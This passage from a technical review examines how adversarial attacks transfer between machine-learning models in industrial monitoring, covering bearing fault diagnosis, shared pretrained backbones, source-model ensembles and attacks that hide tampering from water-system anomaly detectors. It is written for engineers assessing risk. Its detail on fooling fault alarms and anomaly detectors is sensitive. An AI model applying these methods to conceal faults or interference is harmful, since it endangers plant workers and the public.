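The reason a model fails at another plant therefore matters. If the cause is a shifted threshold or a different normal level, attacks developed against the model may still work there. If the model depends on signals that the second plant's model ignores, they probably won't. One way to tell these cases apart is to measure how much data it takes to repair the model.

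*A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) reports tests of a large diagnosis model on ten public bearing datasets. The model was 20.26% accurate on a machine it had not been trained on. Its accuracy rose to 95.63% after it was given five labelled samples of each class from that machine. So few samples could hardly have taught it bearing diagnosis from scratch, so it must already have learned most of what it needed. An attacker with a similar model and a few labelled recordings from a machine might therefore have a strong source model for attacks there, even if the original model was almost useless on that machine.

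## Can an attack carry over to a different task or through a shared component?

A plant may use several models to monitor the same machine, such as one that identifies faults in a bearing and another that estimates how long the bearing will last. An attack on one may have little effect on the other if engineers trained them separately, but if the two share a pretrained backbone, an attacker may be able to mislead both without knowing what either is for.

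### Unrelated models with different jobs

Suppose the diagnosis model takes 2,048 raw vibration readings as input, while the life model takes only the overall vibration level of each window, along with temperature and load. The usual measure of level is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared reading. Take a window with a level of 0.3, and an attacker who adds or subtracts 0.1 at every reading in a pattern unrelated to the signal itself. The new level is

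$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.316$$

This is a rise of about 5%, and random changes of ±0.1 would typically cause the same rise. The life model's input therefore reflects the size of the disturbance but not the pattern that fooled the diagnosis model. Higher vibration usually indicates wear, so the life model would probably predict an earlier failure, which wouldn't help someone who wants to hide a fault.

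If both models take the same raw signal, transfer depends on whether the two tasks use the same features. Telling an inner-race fault from an outer-race fault relies heavily on the spacing of the knocks, while estimating remaining life probably relies more on their strength. An attack that disguises the spacing might therefore not change the life estimate, but one that weakens the knocks to make a damaged bearing look healthy would probably lengthen it too.

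The direction of the error also matters. If $r(x)$ is the predicted life, a small disturbance $\delta$ changes it by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x r(x)$. An attacker hiding a fault needs this change to be positive, so an attack that changes the prediction a lot can still fail if the change is negative.

The closest tests come from outside fault diagnosis. Nowroozi and colleagues' attacks on network-traffic models almost always failed when the source and target had different datasets and different tasks. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, attacks built with a chest X-ray classifier fooled classifiers of everyday photographs, but with the smallest allowed perturbation they often did little better than random noise. Those models may also have been partly related, since developers often start X-ray networks from weights trained on photographs. Both studies changed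 the data along with the task, so a cleaner test would use the same recordings for both models and change only the task.

### How a shared backbone connects different tasks

To adapt a pretrained network, a developer usually keeps its early layers as the backbone, replaces the last layer and trains the result on their own data. The backbone turns an input $x$ into a list of features, $\phi(x)$. A diagnosis model and a life model built on the same backbone both take $\phi(x)$ as input and differ only in how they use it.

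An attacker who has the backbone can search for a small disturbance that changes $\phi(x)$ as much as possible. The search uses only the backbone's gradient, so it needs no labels and no knowledge of the final layers. The final layers of any model built on an unchanged copy of that backbone will then receive the distorted features.

Distorted features don't guarantee a wrong answer, however. If a model's last layer computes $w \cdot \phi(x)$ from the features $\phi(x)$, and the disturbance changes those features by $d$, the output changes by $w \cdot d$. This is zero if $d$ is perpendicular to $w$, and usually small if $d$ points in a random direction. An attacker who wants to cause an error in a model they have never seen therefore has to distort the features a great deal or choose the direction well.

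Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, choose the direction by copying the features of another input, $x_t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x_t) \rVert \quad \text{with } \delta \text{ within the budget}$$

If the match is perfect, any model that relies only on these features must give $x+\delta$ the same output as $x_t$. Suppose $x$ comes from a damaged bearing and $x_t$ is a recording of a healthy one. The diagnosis model would report "normal" and the life model would predict a long life, although the attacker built the disturbance for neither task. In practice, the match is only approximate, and a model that also uses other inputs, such as temperature, could give a different answer.

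### Experiments on adapted image models

Wang and colleagues tested this on four image classifiers, each adapted from a public network. They knew which layers the developer had frozen (left unchanged during retraining) and matched the features at the last useful layer. For a targeted attack, they copied the features of one image from the chosen class. For an untargeted attack, they tried five images from other classes and kept the closest match. They ran 1,000 attempts of each kind.

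| Task of the adapted model | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Recognising irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Recognising flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Targeted attacks succeeded much more often for faces and irises than in most of the bearing experiments, where they often had little effect. The face and iris researchers limited the disturbance with a measure of visible distortion, so the budgets can't be compared directly. The iris model was very sensitive to noise, and untargeted attacks on it succeeded almost every time, whichever layer they matched. Noise can't explain the targeted result, because a random error would rarely pick the chosen person out of 1,000.

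Fewer than 0.3% of the examples from an ordinary attack on the public network's own labels fooled the adapted models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the new last layer, which has different decision boundaries. Their use of the Carlini-Wagner attack may also have contributed, because its small disturbances leave little margin for fooling a different model.

*Headless Horseman* (2020) also describes attacks that don't use the last layer. One of them, which needs no information about the target's classes, lowered an image classifier's accuracy by more than 40%.

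Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, don't need an example of the target class either. They construct an input that makes one feature extremely large and keeps the others near zero. If that feature has a weight of $W_1$ for one class and $W_2$ for another, the ratio of the model's probabilities for the two classes is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(W_1 - W_2)\,\phi_i}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the value of the large feature. With weights of 0.02 and 0.01, a feature value of 1,000 makes the first class about 22,000 times as likely as the second. A value of 50 makes it only about 1.6 times as likely.

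A model that recognised five people matched 87.82% of these inputs to one of the five with more than 99% confidence, compared with 12.60% of random faces of other people. But the attacker can't choose the identity in advance, and needed 48 inputs on average to produce all five at least once.

These inputs can differ from a real image by any amount, so they aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here. They also produce abnormal features. Feature values for ordinary faces never exceeded about 47, and when Rezaei and Liu limited the feature values of their inputs to 50, the attack almost completely stopped working. In a plant, someone who can replace an entire sensor signal could replay a recording of a healthy machine, so the method would matter mostly to an attacker without one.

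### Does retraining more of the network help?

Wang and colleagues' table suggests that an adapted model is safer if its developer retrains more layers. But the four rows also differ in task, public network and budget, so retraining may not explain the difference. Varying the layer that the attacker matches within one model gives better evidence. For traffic signs, the attack worked best at layer 10, the last frozen layer. It did worse at deeper layers, which retraining had changed, and at earlier layers, because copying another image's basic edges and lines requires a larger disturbance.

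Rezaei and Liu found a smaller effect. Their attack weakened as they retrained more layers, but it remained effective. Adding two new layers reduced its success rate only from 87.82% to 85.67%. This is probably because their inputs produce feature values about 20 times larger than normal, so modest changes in the weights weaken the attack less than they would weaken one that has to stay invisible.

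Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, designed an attack for networks whose layers continue to change during retraining. They noticed that the earliest layers change least, probably because these respond to edges and textures that most images share. They therefore look for one fixed disturbance that makes the first layer's output as large as possible across many images:

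$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \lVert \phi_1(x+\delta) \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le 0.05$$

Here $\phi_1$ is the output of the first layer, and pixels run from 0 to 1. The inflated values hide the useful features from every later layer. The researchers built the disturbance with the pretrained network and its training images, then tested it on models adapted to ten tasks, including recognising cars, pets, food and aircraft. Their strongest version also uses artificial noise images so that it depends less on the original training data.

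| Pretrained network | Error after a constant shift | Error after the best older attack | Error after Ban and Dong's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 12.97% | 59.34% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.76% | 69.28% | 77.80% |
| Vision transformer | 12.52% | 77.69% | 95.30% |

These are average error rates over the ten tasks, including errors the models would have made without the attack. The constant shift adds 0.05 to every pixel and shows that a change of this size needn't do much damage, though random noise would have been a more demanding comparison. The error rates also varied widely between tasks. With ResNet-101, the attack raised the error to 94.99% on pets but only to 11.40% on house numbers.

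These results call for some caution because Ban and Dong ran each experiment once. They also saved the disturbance at four stages of the search and reported the best result. An attacker who can't see the target's outputs couldn't tell which stage worked best.

Even so, retraining a whole network doesn't guarantee protection, and more retraining can make the network more vulnerable. On one task, between the fifth and nineteenth passes through the training data, accuracy on unmodified images rose from 95.38% to 97.01%, while accuracy on attacked images fell from 55.02% to 28.96%.

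An attack's success on the pretrained network was also a poor predictor of its success on the models adapted from it. For ResNet-101, an older attack aimed at the classifier's answers caused an error rate of 88.14% on the original image collection but only 43.86% on the adapted models. The basic first-layer attack raised errors to 37.44% on the original collection and 66.95% on the adapted models. An engineer who compares attacks only by their error rates on the original collection could therefore miss the one that is more dangerous to the adapted models.

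Ban and Dong also attacked models that locate objects in an image or label every pixel. On object detection, their attack lowered the standard accuracy score to 26.5, while the older attacks lowered it to between 29.8 and 34.2. The difference was smaller for pixel labelling, where their best version lowered the score to 39.38 and the best older attack lowered it to 40.63. They compare the attacks only with one another, so the total drop in accuracy is unclear.

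*Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) extends these tests to vision transformers adapted for classification, detection and pixel labelling, including models in which the developer retrained only a small set of parameters. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) trained 352 models from 21 families of backbones, using four fine-tuning methods. Attacks that used only the backbone were more effective than attacks built with limited knowledge of the adapted model. Keeping the retraining data and settings secret may therefore give little protection if the backbone is public.

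*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) proposes a targeted attack built on a public backbone without access to the final task. According to the paper, earlier attacks of this kind were untargeted. An attacker would need a targeted attack to make a faulty bearing look normal.

### Pretrained models for vibration and inspection

Visual inspection systems that start from a public image network most closely resemble the ones in these experiments. A camera image of a metal surface passes through the same early layers as a photograph of a pet, and Ban and Dong's results suggest that those layers may change little during retraining. The damage would still depend on the inspection task, just as it differed between pets and house numbers in the experiments.

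The evidence is weaker for sensor signals. Rezaei and Liu report that their attack also worked on a speech model that they had first trained on spoken digits and then retrained to recognise commands. Sound resembles vibration more than a photograph does, but these inputs again had no size limit.

A shared backbone could remove the differences in sampling rate and scaling that are one of the main obstacles to transfer between plants. A supplier's vibration backbone may require every site to convert its recordings to the same sampling rate, window length and scale. A disturbance in that format would have the same frequencies at every site, although the machines' fault frequencies would still differ.

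Plants also have a strong reason to keep most of a backbone frozen, because they have few labelled faults. The rotating-machinery model described earlier needed five labelled samples per class for a new machine, which would be very little data for retraining a large network. When Wang and colleagues reduced a training set of face images from 90 to 50 per person, a model with only its last layer retrained was still 97.69% accurate, but retraining two more layers reduced accuracy to 19.1%. The plants with the least fault data may therefore be the most likely to use the kind of adapted model that is easiest to attack.

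### Getting hold of a supplier's model

All of these attacks require the attacker to have the same backbone as the target. *Smart App Attack* (2022) argues that this may be unrealistic for Android apps, because the attacker may not know which pretrained model an app uses and because developers retrain models in different ways, which can make the attacks fail. An industrial supplier may also keep its backbone private.

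Keeping a model private offers less protection if the supplier sells it to anyone who asks. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could pose as a customer to get a private model. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) likewise assumes that attackers can buy or download the backbone. However, if the supplier provides the model only as an online service, a customer might receive its outputs but not its weights.

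An attacker can sometimes find out which public backbone a model uses. For each candidate backbone, Wang and colleagues made an image that reduces the backbone's features to nearly zero. If the target uses the same backbone, the image has almost no influence on its output, and all classes get similar scores. They measured the inequality of the scores on a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1. In tests on seven models, the inequality was below 0.058 when the backbones matched and above 0.443 when they didn't. The method also distinguished two releases of the same Google network. However, it requires access to the target's scores and works only if the developer retrained just the last layer.

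If a customer receives only a version already adapted to their own site, the source and target are two models adapted from the same original. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) tested this arrangement with image models for two similar kinds of data. Attacks transferred better between models adapted from the same network than between models trained independently. The study also warns that an attacker could publish a pretrained model and wait for others to build on it.

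### Shared signal processing

Models can share a weakness without sharing any trained weights. Suppose a plant records vibration at 48,000 readings a second, and one program reduces this to 12,000 by keeping every fourth reading. If the program doesn't first filter out high frequencies, a tone at 11,000 Hz will appear in the reduced signal at 1,000 Hz. Both the diagnosis model and the life model would then receive a 1,000 Hz vibration that the machine never produced.

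The false tone might not make both models give wrong answers, because one might rely on 1,000 Hz while the other ignores it. Unlike an attack that copies the features of a healthy bearing, a false tone doesn't inherently lead to a wrong answer that helps the attacker. The attacker would still need a source model, or some knowledge of the machine, to choose a tone that affects the answer.

### Identical models at several plants

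If a supplier installs identical copies of a model at several plants, an attacker who obtains one copy doesn't need the attack to transfer between models. The copy has the same gradient as the target, so any attack built on it is a white-box attack on every plant that uses the model. Tests of transfer between different networks therefore don't measure this risk. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, for example, WDCNN resisted most attacks built on other networks but failed when attacked directly.

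The attacker still has to handle differences between the plants' signals. Without access to a plant's live readings, they need one disturbance that works on many signals, as Ban and Dong's does on many images. Local settings also affect whether an attack transfers. Two plants may use identical weights but scale their sensor readings differently, or one may raise an alarm at a 50% probability of a fault and the other at 90%. The alarm with the 90% threshold would be easier to suppress, because a smaller drop in the probability would be enough.

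Updates can make the attacker's copy out of date. But if the new version starts from the old weights, it is also adapted from the same original, so an attack might still work after the update for the same reason that it works after fine-tuning.

The same problem can arise within one plant. If two sensors on a machine feed two copies of the same model, the second copy protects against a broken sensor but adds little protection against an attacker who can alter both signals. Both alarms can then fail together, a common-cause failure. If the second alarm used a different network, the attack would have to transfer to it, unless both networks started from the same backbone.

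## What makes transfer more or less likely?

When an attacker has no copy of the target model, their chances depend on the source model they choose, the data they train it on and the attack method they use. They also depend on the plant's target model and how signals are processed before reaching it. Researchers have measured most of these factors on photographs, handwritten digits or malware, and only a few on industrial signals.

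### Simple and smooth source models

Demontis and colleagues turned their first-order analysis of transfer into three measures:

$$S = \lVert \nabla_x L_t(x) \rVert \qquad R = \cos\theta \qquad V = \mathrm{Var}\big[L_s(x)\big]$$

$S$ is the size of the target's input gradient, $R$ is gradient alignment, and $V$ is how much the source's loss on the same input varies when the attacker retrains the source on different samples of the same kind of data. If the budget limits the change to each reading, $S$ should be the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

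To test these measures, the researchers trained six kinds of model to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, including linear classifiers, neural networks and random forests. Each kind had a simple and a complex version. The simple neural network, for example, had a penalty on large weights. The researchers trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images each, and repeated the experiment on ten splits of the data.

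Within each kind of model that allowed gradient-based attacks, the simple version had a smaller $S$ and made fewer errors under direct attack. It also had a lower $V$, and attacks built on it transferred better on average. The higher the alignment $R$ between two models, the closer a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a direct one. The same patterns appeared in Android malware detectors that read 5,000 yes-or-no features, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to each app.

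$S$ and $V$ are only useful for comparing models of the same kind. The complex logistic classifier, for example, had the largest $S$ but wasn't the easiest to fool. An engineer can calculate $S$ from the plant's own model, but calculating $R$ also requires a guess at the attacker's model.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied a related puzzle. Adversarial training with a small budget makes an image network a better source of attacks, but training with a large budget makes it a worse one. Their explanation starts from the second-order approximation of the source's loss:

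$$L_s(x+\delta) \approx L_s(x) + \delta \cdot g_s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves. Zhang and colleagues measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of $H$, averaged over many inputs. A smaller value means a smoother model. If the input is at a minimum of the loss, $g_s$ is zero, and the worst disturbance of overall size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about half the largest eigenvalue at that input times $\varepsilon^2$. Adversarial training penalises this rise, so it makes the model smoother.

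But it also trains the source on altered images that the target never saw, which turns the two models' gradients away from each other. As the training budget grows, the source gets much smoother at first and then hardly any smoother, while gradient alignment keeps falling. Transfer therefore rises and then drops. These are some of the untargeted success rates, with the attack's budget on the pixel scale from 0 to 255:

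| Data and budget | Target | Ordinary source | Adversarially trained source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 | DenseNet-121 | 70.7% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | VGG-16 | 71.4% | 82.7% |
| ImageNette, 8 | MobileNetV2 | 18.3% | 59.3% |
| ImageNette, 16 | MobileNetV2 | 49.3% | 97.5% |

ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Other ways of smoothing the source did even better, and combining two of them raised the figure in the third row from 18.3% to 73.1%.

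The smoothest source model isn't always the best, which partly conflicts with Demontis and colleagues' advice to use the simplest one. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss, produced less smooth models than a direct penalty on the input gradient did. Those models were still better sources in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10, but they were worse in 11 of 12 on ImageNette.

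The bearing experiments compared network designs but did not compare how smooth the source models were. If the image results hold for vibration data, an attacker who deliberately smoothed the source model could get much more transfer than those experiments found. An engineer who tests only with ordinary source models could miss this extra transfer.

### Similar training data

Attacks can transfer even when the source model wasn't trained on the target's training examples. In Demontis and colleagues' experiments with models that tell 8s from 9s, the source and target shared no training images. Attacks built on simple source models transferred about as well when those models were trained on 1,180 images as when they were trained on all 5,900. However, the source and target images came from the same collection, and 8s and 9s are easy to tell apart. A plant's fault records are more varied, so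 training a source model on 1,180 signals may not work as well.

Zhang and colleagues tested how transfer changes when the source's data differ in kind, by altering the source's training images in several ways and leaving the target's unchanged. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, lowered the success rate against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 79.9% to 57.1% when applied to a small share of the images, and to 31.3% when applied to most of them. Masking out small patches of the images, which leaves the labels correct, lowered it only to 78.7%. The methods that changed the labels also reduced gradient alignment the most.

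That may matter for plants that label faults differently. A source model trained to distinguish four bearing states and a target trained to distinguish ten learn different class boundaries, even if both are trained on the same recordings. However, a blended label isn't the same as a coarser one, and nobody has tested this on bearings.

Training the source model on data similar to the target's usually helps the attacker, but the industrial evidence is mixed. In the simulated aircraft engines, attacks from source models trained on a different dataset sometimes did more damage than those from models trained on the target's own. An engineer shouldn't count on dissimilar data to stop an attack.

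### Attacking several source models at once

An attacker can train several source models and look for one disturbance that fools them all. A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose every model's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part that all models share and a private part that is perpendicular to everyone else's. If the alignment between any two models is $\rho$, the average gradient of $k$ sources has an alignment with a new target of

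$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/k}}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, one source gives 0.1, four give about 0.18, and the limit is about 0.32 however many are used. As the number of sources $k$ grows, the parts specific to each source cancel, leaving the part they share.

Real models are less tidy, but experiments point the same way. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five networks trained on ImageNet, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They attacked four networks together and tried the result on the fifth:

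| | One source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: the new target gives a wrong label | 61% to 95% | 94% to 100% |
| Typical change per pixel (out of 255) | About 23 | About 17 |
| Targeted: the new target gives the chosen label | 0% to 4% | 11% to 46% |
| Typical change per pixel (out of 255) | About 23 | About 30 |

The untargeted attack from four sources worked better with a smaller disturbance. The targeted attack used a larger disturbance, but that doesn't explain its success, because enlarging the disturbance from a single source didn't help.

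The researchers also sent their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they didn't know. Of the images built on one network, 57% received labels unrelated to the true content and 2% received labels close to the chosen one. For images built on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged the labels by eye because the service used different categories, but this is one of the few tests in which the attacker had neither the target's training data nor any of its outputs to learn from.

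Liu and colleagues suggest why attacks that aim for a chosen label transfer so badly. They moved one photograph along the gradient of one network and along a random direction, and recorded the labels that each network gave. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. A one-step attack searches along a single line, so it will seldom reach the label the attacker wants. The boundary of the correctly labelled region was similar across the networks, and an untargeted attack only has to cross that boundary. Far from the original image, however, the networks gave different labels.

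A fault diagnosis model with four classes has only three wrong answers, so a targeted attack is much more likely to produce the one the attacker wants by chance than it would be against a model with many classes. Targeted attacks could still fail to transfer if the two models disagree about which class lies across the decision boundary, and they did transfer less well than untargeted attacks between bearing models.

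Liu and colleagues found that untargeted attacks transferred easily between networks whose gradients were almost perpendicular, which is difficult to reconcile with the gradient explanation. Part of the reason may be that even a small alignment can be meaningful with so many inputs. Two unrelated gradients with 150,000 entries, about the size of these images, would typically have a cosine of around 0.003, so a cosine of 0.05 would look negligible but be far above chance. The disturbances were also large enough that the gradient at the starting image did not reliably indicate how the network would respond farther from it.

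There is very little industrial evidence on using several source models. The "ensemble" in Kim and colleagues' spectrogram attack on bearings combines two window lengths rather than several models. In *CITADEL*, attacking several surrogates at once produced the highest evasion rate, but it was still below 2%. The calculation also suggests that averaging over six networks trained on one test rig won't cancel that rig's quirks, because all six have learned them and they are therefore in the shared part. To remove them, an attacker would need source models trained on several machines.

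### The size of the disturbance

A larger budget nearly always increases transfer. When Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary source against a VGG-16 on ImageNette, the success rate was 11.2% at a budget of 4, 28.7% at 8 and 61.7% at 16. The bearing experiments used a budget of 0.1, or about 13 on this scale, which is in the range where a small change makes a large difference.

Liu and colleagues could fool a network with changes averaging less than 2 out of 255, but these changes rarely fooled the other networks.

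The budget also changes which source looks best. In the table of adversarially trained sources, the ordinary source was ahead in the CIFAR-10 test at a budget of 4 but far behind in both ImageNette tests. A plant that tests at one budget with one surrogate could therefore prioritize the wrong attack.

### One step or many against tree ensembles

For some pairs of bearing networks, running PGD for more steps weakened its effect on the target. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a random forest that detects Windows malware. They present the work as relevant to energy networks but tested it on ordinary program files.

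A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which compares certain features with fixed thresholds. Its output doesn't change until a feature crosses a threshold, so it has no useful gradient, and neither $S$ nor $R$ applies to it. The attacker has to build the disturbance on another kind of model.

Demontis and colleagues found that forests could be fragile. One of their trees told 8s from 9s by checking whether a single pixel was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028 and changed the tree's answer. Trees choose their thresholds from values in the training data, so a pixel that is nearly always black in one class can get a threshold just above zero. An attack that changes almost every pixel is likely to cross such a threshold somewhere in each tree. In the malware tests, where the attacker could change only a few features,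 the forests were much more robust.

A process model could have the same weakness if it relied on a variable that stays at zero in normal operation, such as the flow through a closed valve. An engineer can check this by listing the forest's thresholds and comparing each one's distance from normal readings with the sensor's noise.

Alevcan and colleagues' forest had 200 trees and read 30 features of each file. Their source was a small neural network that they trained on the forest's own answers. They scaled each feature to have a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. The table gives the share of altered samples that the forest got wrong:

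| Budget | FGSM, one step | PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% |

The forest misclassified 11.8% of unaltered samples, so at the smallest budget FGSM added only about seven points.

FGSM did better than PGD at every budget, but comparing them at equal budgets somewhat favors FGSM. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget, while PGD left some features short of the limit, so its perturbations were about 21% smaller overall. At a budget of 0.10, PGD's perturbations were about as large as FGSM's would be at 0.078. FGSM already scored 38.9% at 0.075, so the nine-point gap at 0.10 shrinks to about three points when the perturbations are the same size. At the largest budget, a gap of about eight points remains after this correction.

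The paper attributes the result to overfitting to the source, as Kim and colleagues did for bearings, but its own figures don't support this well. Its transferability score is the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the source. The scores imply that both attacks fooled the source about 66% of the time at every budget from 0.01 to 0.20. If so, PGD was no better than FGSM at fooling the source, and there is no sign that it fit the source more closely, as the explanation requires. The scores also contradict the paper's description of success on the source as rising with the budget.

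A simpler explanation is that a disturbance crosses more thresholds when it pushes all 30 features to the limit than when it leaves some partway there.

The result also comes from one source and one forest. The reported significance test ($p < 0.002$) compares the two attacks across eight budgets, so it shows only that the gap was consistent for this pair. The researchers did not turn the altered features back into working files, so they describe their rates as an upper bound. A modest lesson for engineers is that an attack test should include a one-step method, because it takes very little compute and is sometimes the more damaging of the two.

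### Disturbances from a trained generator

Attackers can also train generators for time series, as they can for images. In *GENADA*, a network $G$ reads a signal and produces the disturbance directly:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh\big(G(x)\big)$$

The $\tanh$ function keeps every change within the budget. $G$ is trained to make the binary classifier output the wrong label, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. After training, each attack takes one pass through $G$, or a few in the iterative version.

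The paper tests this on three public datasets with two classes each: household electricity use (PowerCons), hand movements (GunPoint) and food spectra (Strawberry). The perturbation budgets were 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. Against a recurrent network on PowerCons, the iterative generator changed 67.4% of the predictions, FGSM 36.1% and ten-step FGSM 11.3%. This suggests that the network's gradients at individual signals were a poor guide, and that learning from many signals at once avoided the problem. Against a convolutional network on GunPoint, ten-step FGSM changed 98.9% of the predictions and the single-pass generator 87.3%. The generator figures are the best from several designs, so they slightly overstate the generators' performance.

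*GENADA* claims that its generators transfer, but it means that the generator $G$ can have a different architecture from the classifier it attacks. $G$ still learns from that classifier's gradients, so the attack is white-box during training. The paper doesn't report how well a generator trained against one classifier works against another.

Another version learns from a stored set of disturbances produced by an ordinary gradient attack. An attacker could build that set on a source model and then use the generator on a plant's signals, which would be a true transfer attack. Generators trained on paintings and X-rays transferred between image models. Because a generator has to find changes that work across a whole dataset, it may depend less on the details of a single signal, but it could still overfit to the one classifier it learned from. Training $G$ against the recurrent network and testing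 it on the convolutional one would show whether it transfers between time-series models, using the datasets and models already in *GENADA*.

### The target's type and preprocessing

Changing the type of model doesn't guarantee protection. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020), a thesis, measures transfer between network intrusion detectors. In its example, an operator discovers that attackers are evading a detector that has convolutional and recurrent layers, and replaces it with a plain multilayer perceptron. The new detector still misses 90% of the malicious traffic that evaded the old one, which is a transfer rate in the strict sense. The bearing networks gave much less consistent results, so 90% may not be typical of changing models.

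Some intrusion detectors learn only from normal traffic. A common design uses an autoencoder $A$, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is too high:

$$\lVert x - A(x) \rVert^2 > \tau$$

An attacker has to lower the reconstruction error of malicious traffic below the threshold $\tau$. Two autoencoders trained on the same traffic should both reconstruct typical traffic well, so a change that makes malicious traffic more typical could plausibly evade both. A change probably won't transfer if it relies on a gap in one autoencoder's training that lets it reconstruct some unusual inputs well. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) covers ways to detect such attacks and cites a study on making them transfer between autoencoder-based detectors.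 An anomaly detector may therefore be vulnerable to transferred attacks even though it has no fault classes to confuse.

Preprocessing can remove a disturbance before the target sees it. Suppose a plant replaces each reading with the average of four neighbouring ones. The effect on a disturbance of 0.1 depends on its shape:

| Disturbance of 0.1 per reading | Size after averaging |
|---|---|
| Same direction at every reading | 0.1 |
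| Random direction at each reading | About 0.05 |
| Alternating up and down | 0 |

*GENADA* notes that FGSM and its iterative version often leave visible high-frequency traces in time series. Averaging would weaken those traces. An attacker who knows about the averaging can include it in the source model, so that the gradient favours slow changes that survive it and most of the protection disappears.

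No industrial transfer study seems to have isolated the effect of differences in how the source and target prepare their inputs. The bearing networks received signals in the same form as their source, and the malware forest and its source read the same 30 features. Demontis and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the target's features. An attacker who has to guess a plant's filters and scaling would probably do worse than these experiments suggest.

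### The factors compared

| Factor | Effect on transfer | Strength of evidence | What the plant's engineer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler or smoother source model | More, up to a point | Good for images and Android malware; untested on industrial signals | Can't control it, but can test with smooth surrogates |
| Source data similar to the target's | Usually more | Good for images; mixed for simulated engines | Restrict access to labelled recordings |
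| Several source models | More, especially for targeted attacks | Strong for images; one weak industrial result | Can't control it, but can test with several surrogates |
| Targeted instead of untargeted attack | Less | Strong for images; supported on bearings | Can't control it; the distinction vanishes for a two-outcome alarm |
| Larger budget | More | Strong, including on wearable sensors | Measure transfer at several budgets |
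| More attack steps | Varies between pairs of models | Moderate: bearings and one malware forest | Test both one-step and iterative attacks |
| Generator trained in advance | More than noise on images; unknown on time series | Moderate for images; no true transfer test on time series | Can't control it |
| Aligned gradients | More | Good for digits and Android malware | Measure it against surrogates, but not against the attacker's real model |
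| Target sensitive to small changes | More | Good for digits and Android malware | Measure it directly and choose a less sensitive model |
| Random forest as target | More if many features change, less if few do | Moderate: digits and malware | Check for thresholds close to normal readings |
| Preprocessing the attacker doesn't know | Probably less | Calculation only | Choose it, and keep the details private |

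## Would a transferred attack work on a running plant?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers altered stored data. They had data like the target's, wrote directly to the signal, lined up the disturbance exactly with the model's input and could change every reading within the budget. An attacker on a running plant might have none of these advantages. Losing some of them matters less than one might expect, and an intruder who has all of them may not need a transfer attack.

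### Fewer data and fewer channels

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect of limiting the attacker's data and channels. They attacked an autoencoder-based anomaly detector for a water distribution system, using data from BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 channels, and 82 channels from WADI, a physical testbed in Singapore. Both datasets include periods when someone interfered with the process. The attacker tries to hide this interference by altering readings on their way to the central monitoring system.

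The researchers compared three attacks. A replay substitutes readings from an earlier day. A white-box attack checks each change against the detector. Their black-box attack uses a network trained only on normal operation to make anomalous readings look normal, without access to the detector. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of anomalous time steps that it flags, so low recall means the attack succeeded.

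| Channels the attacker can alter | Method | Recall, BATADAL | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One controller's | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| One controller's | White-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One controller's | Black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| One controller's, with no view of the rest | Black-box | 0.39 | 0.45 |

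An attacker who controls every channel does best with a replay, which requires no model. On WADI, when the attacker can change only one controller's channels, a replay has almost no effect, probably because the old readings don't match the untouched ones. The black-box method still cuts recall by nearly half in that case. Erba and colleagues conclude that replays fail unless the attacker controls about 95% of the channels. Their own figure of 0.36 on BATADAL doesn't fit this conclusion, so the choice of channels must matter as well as the number.

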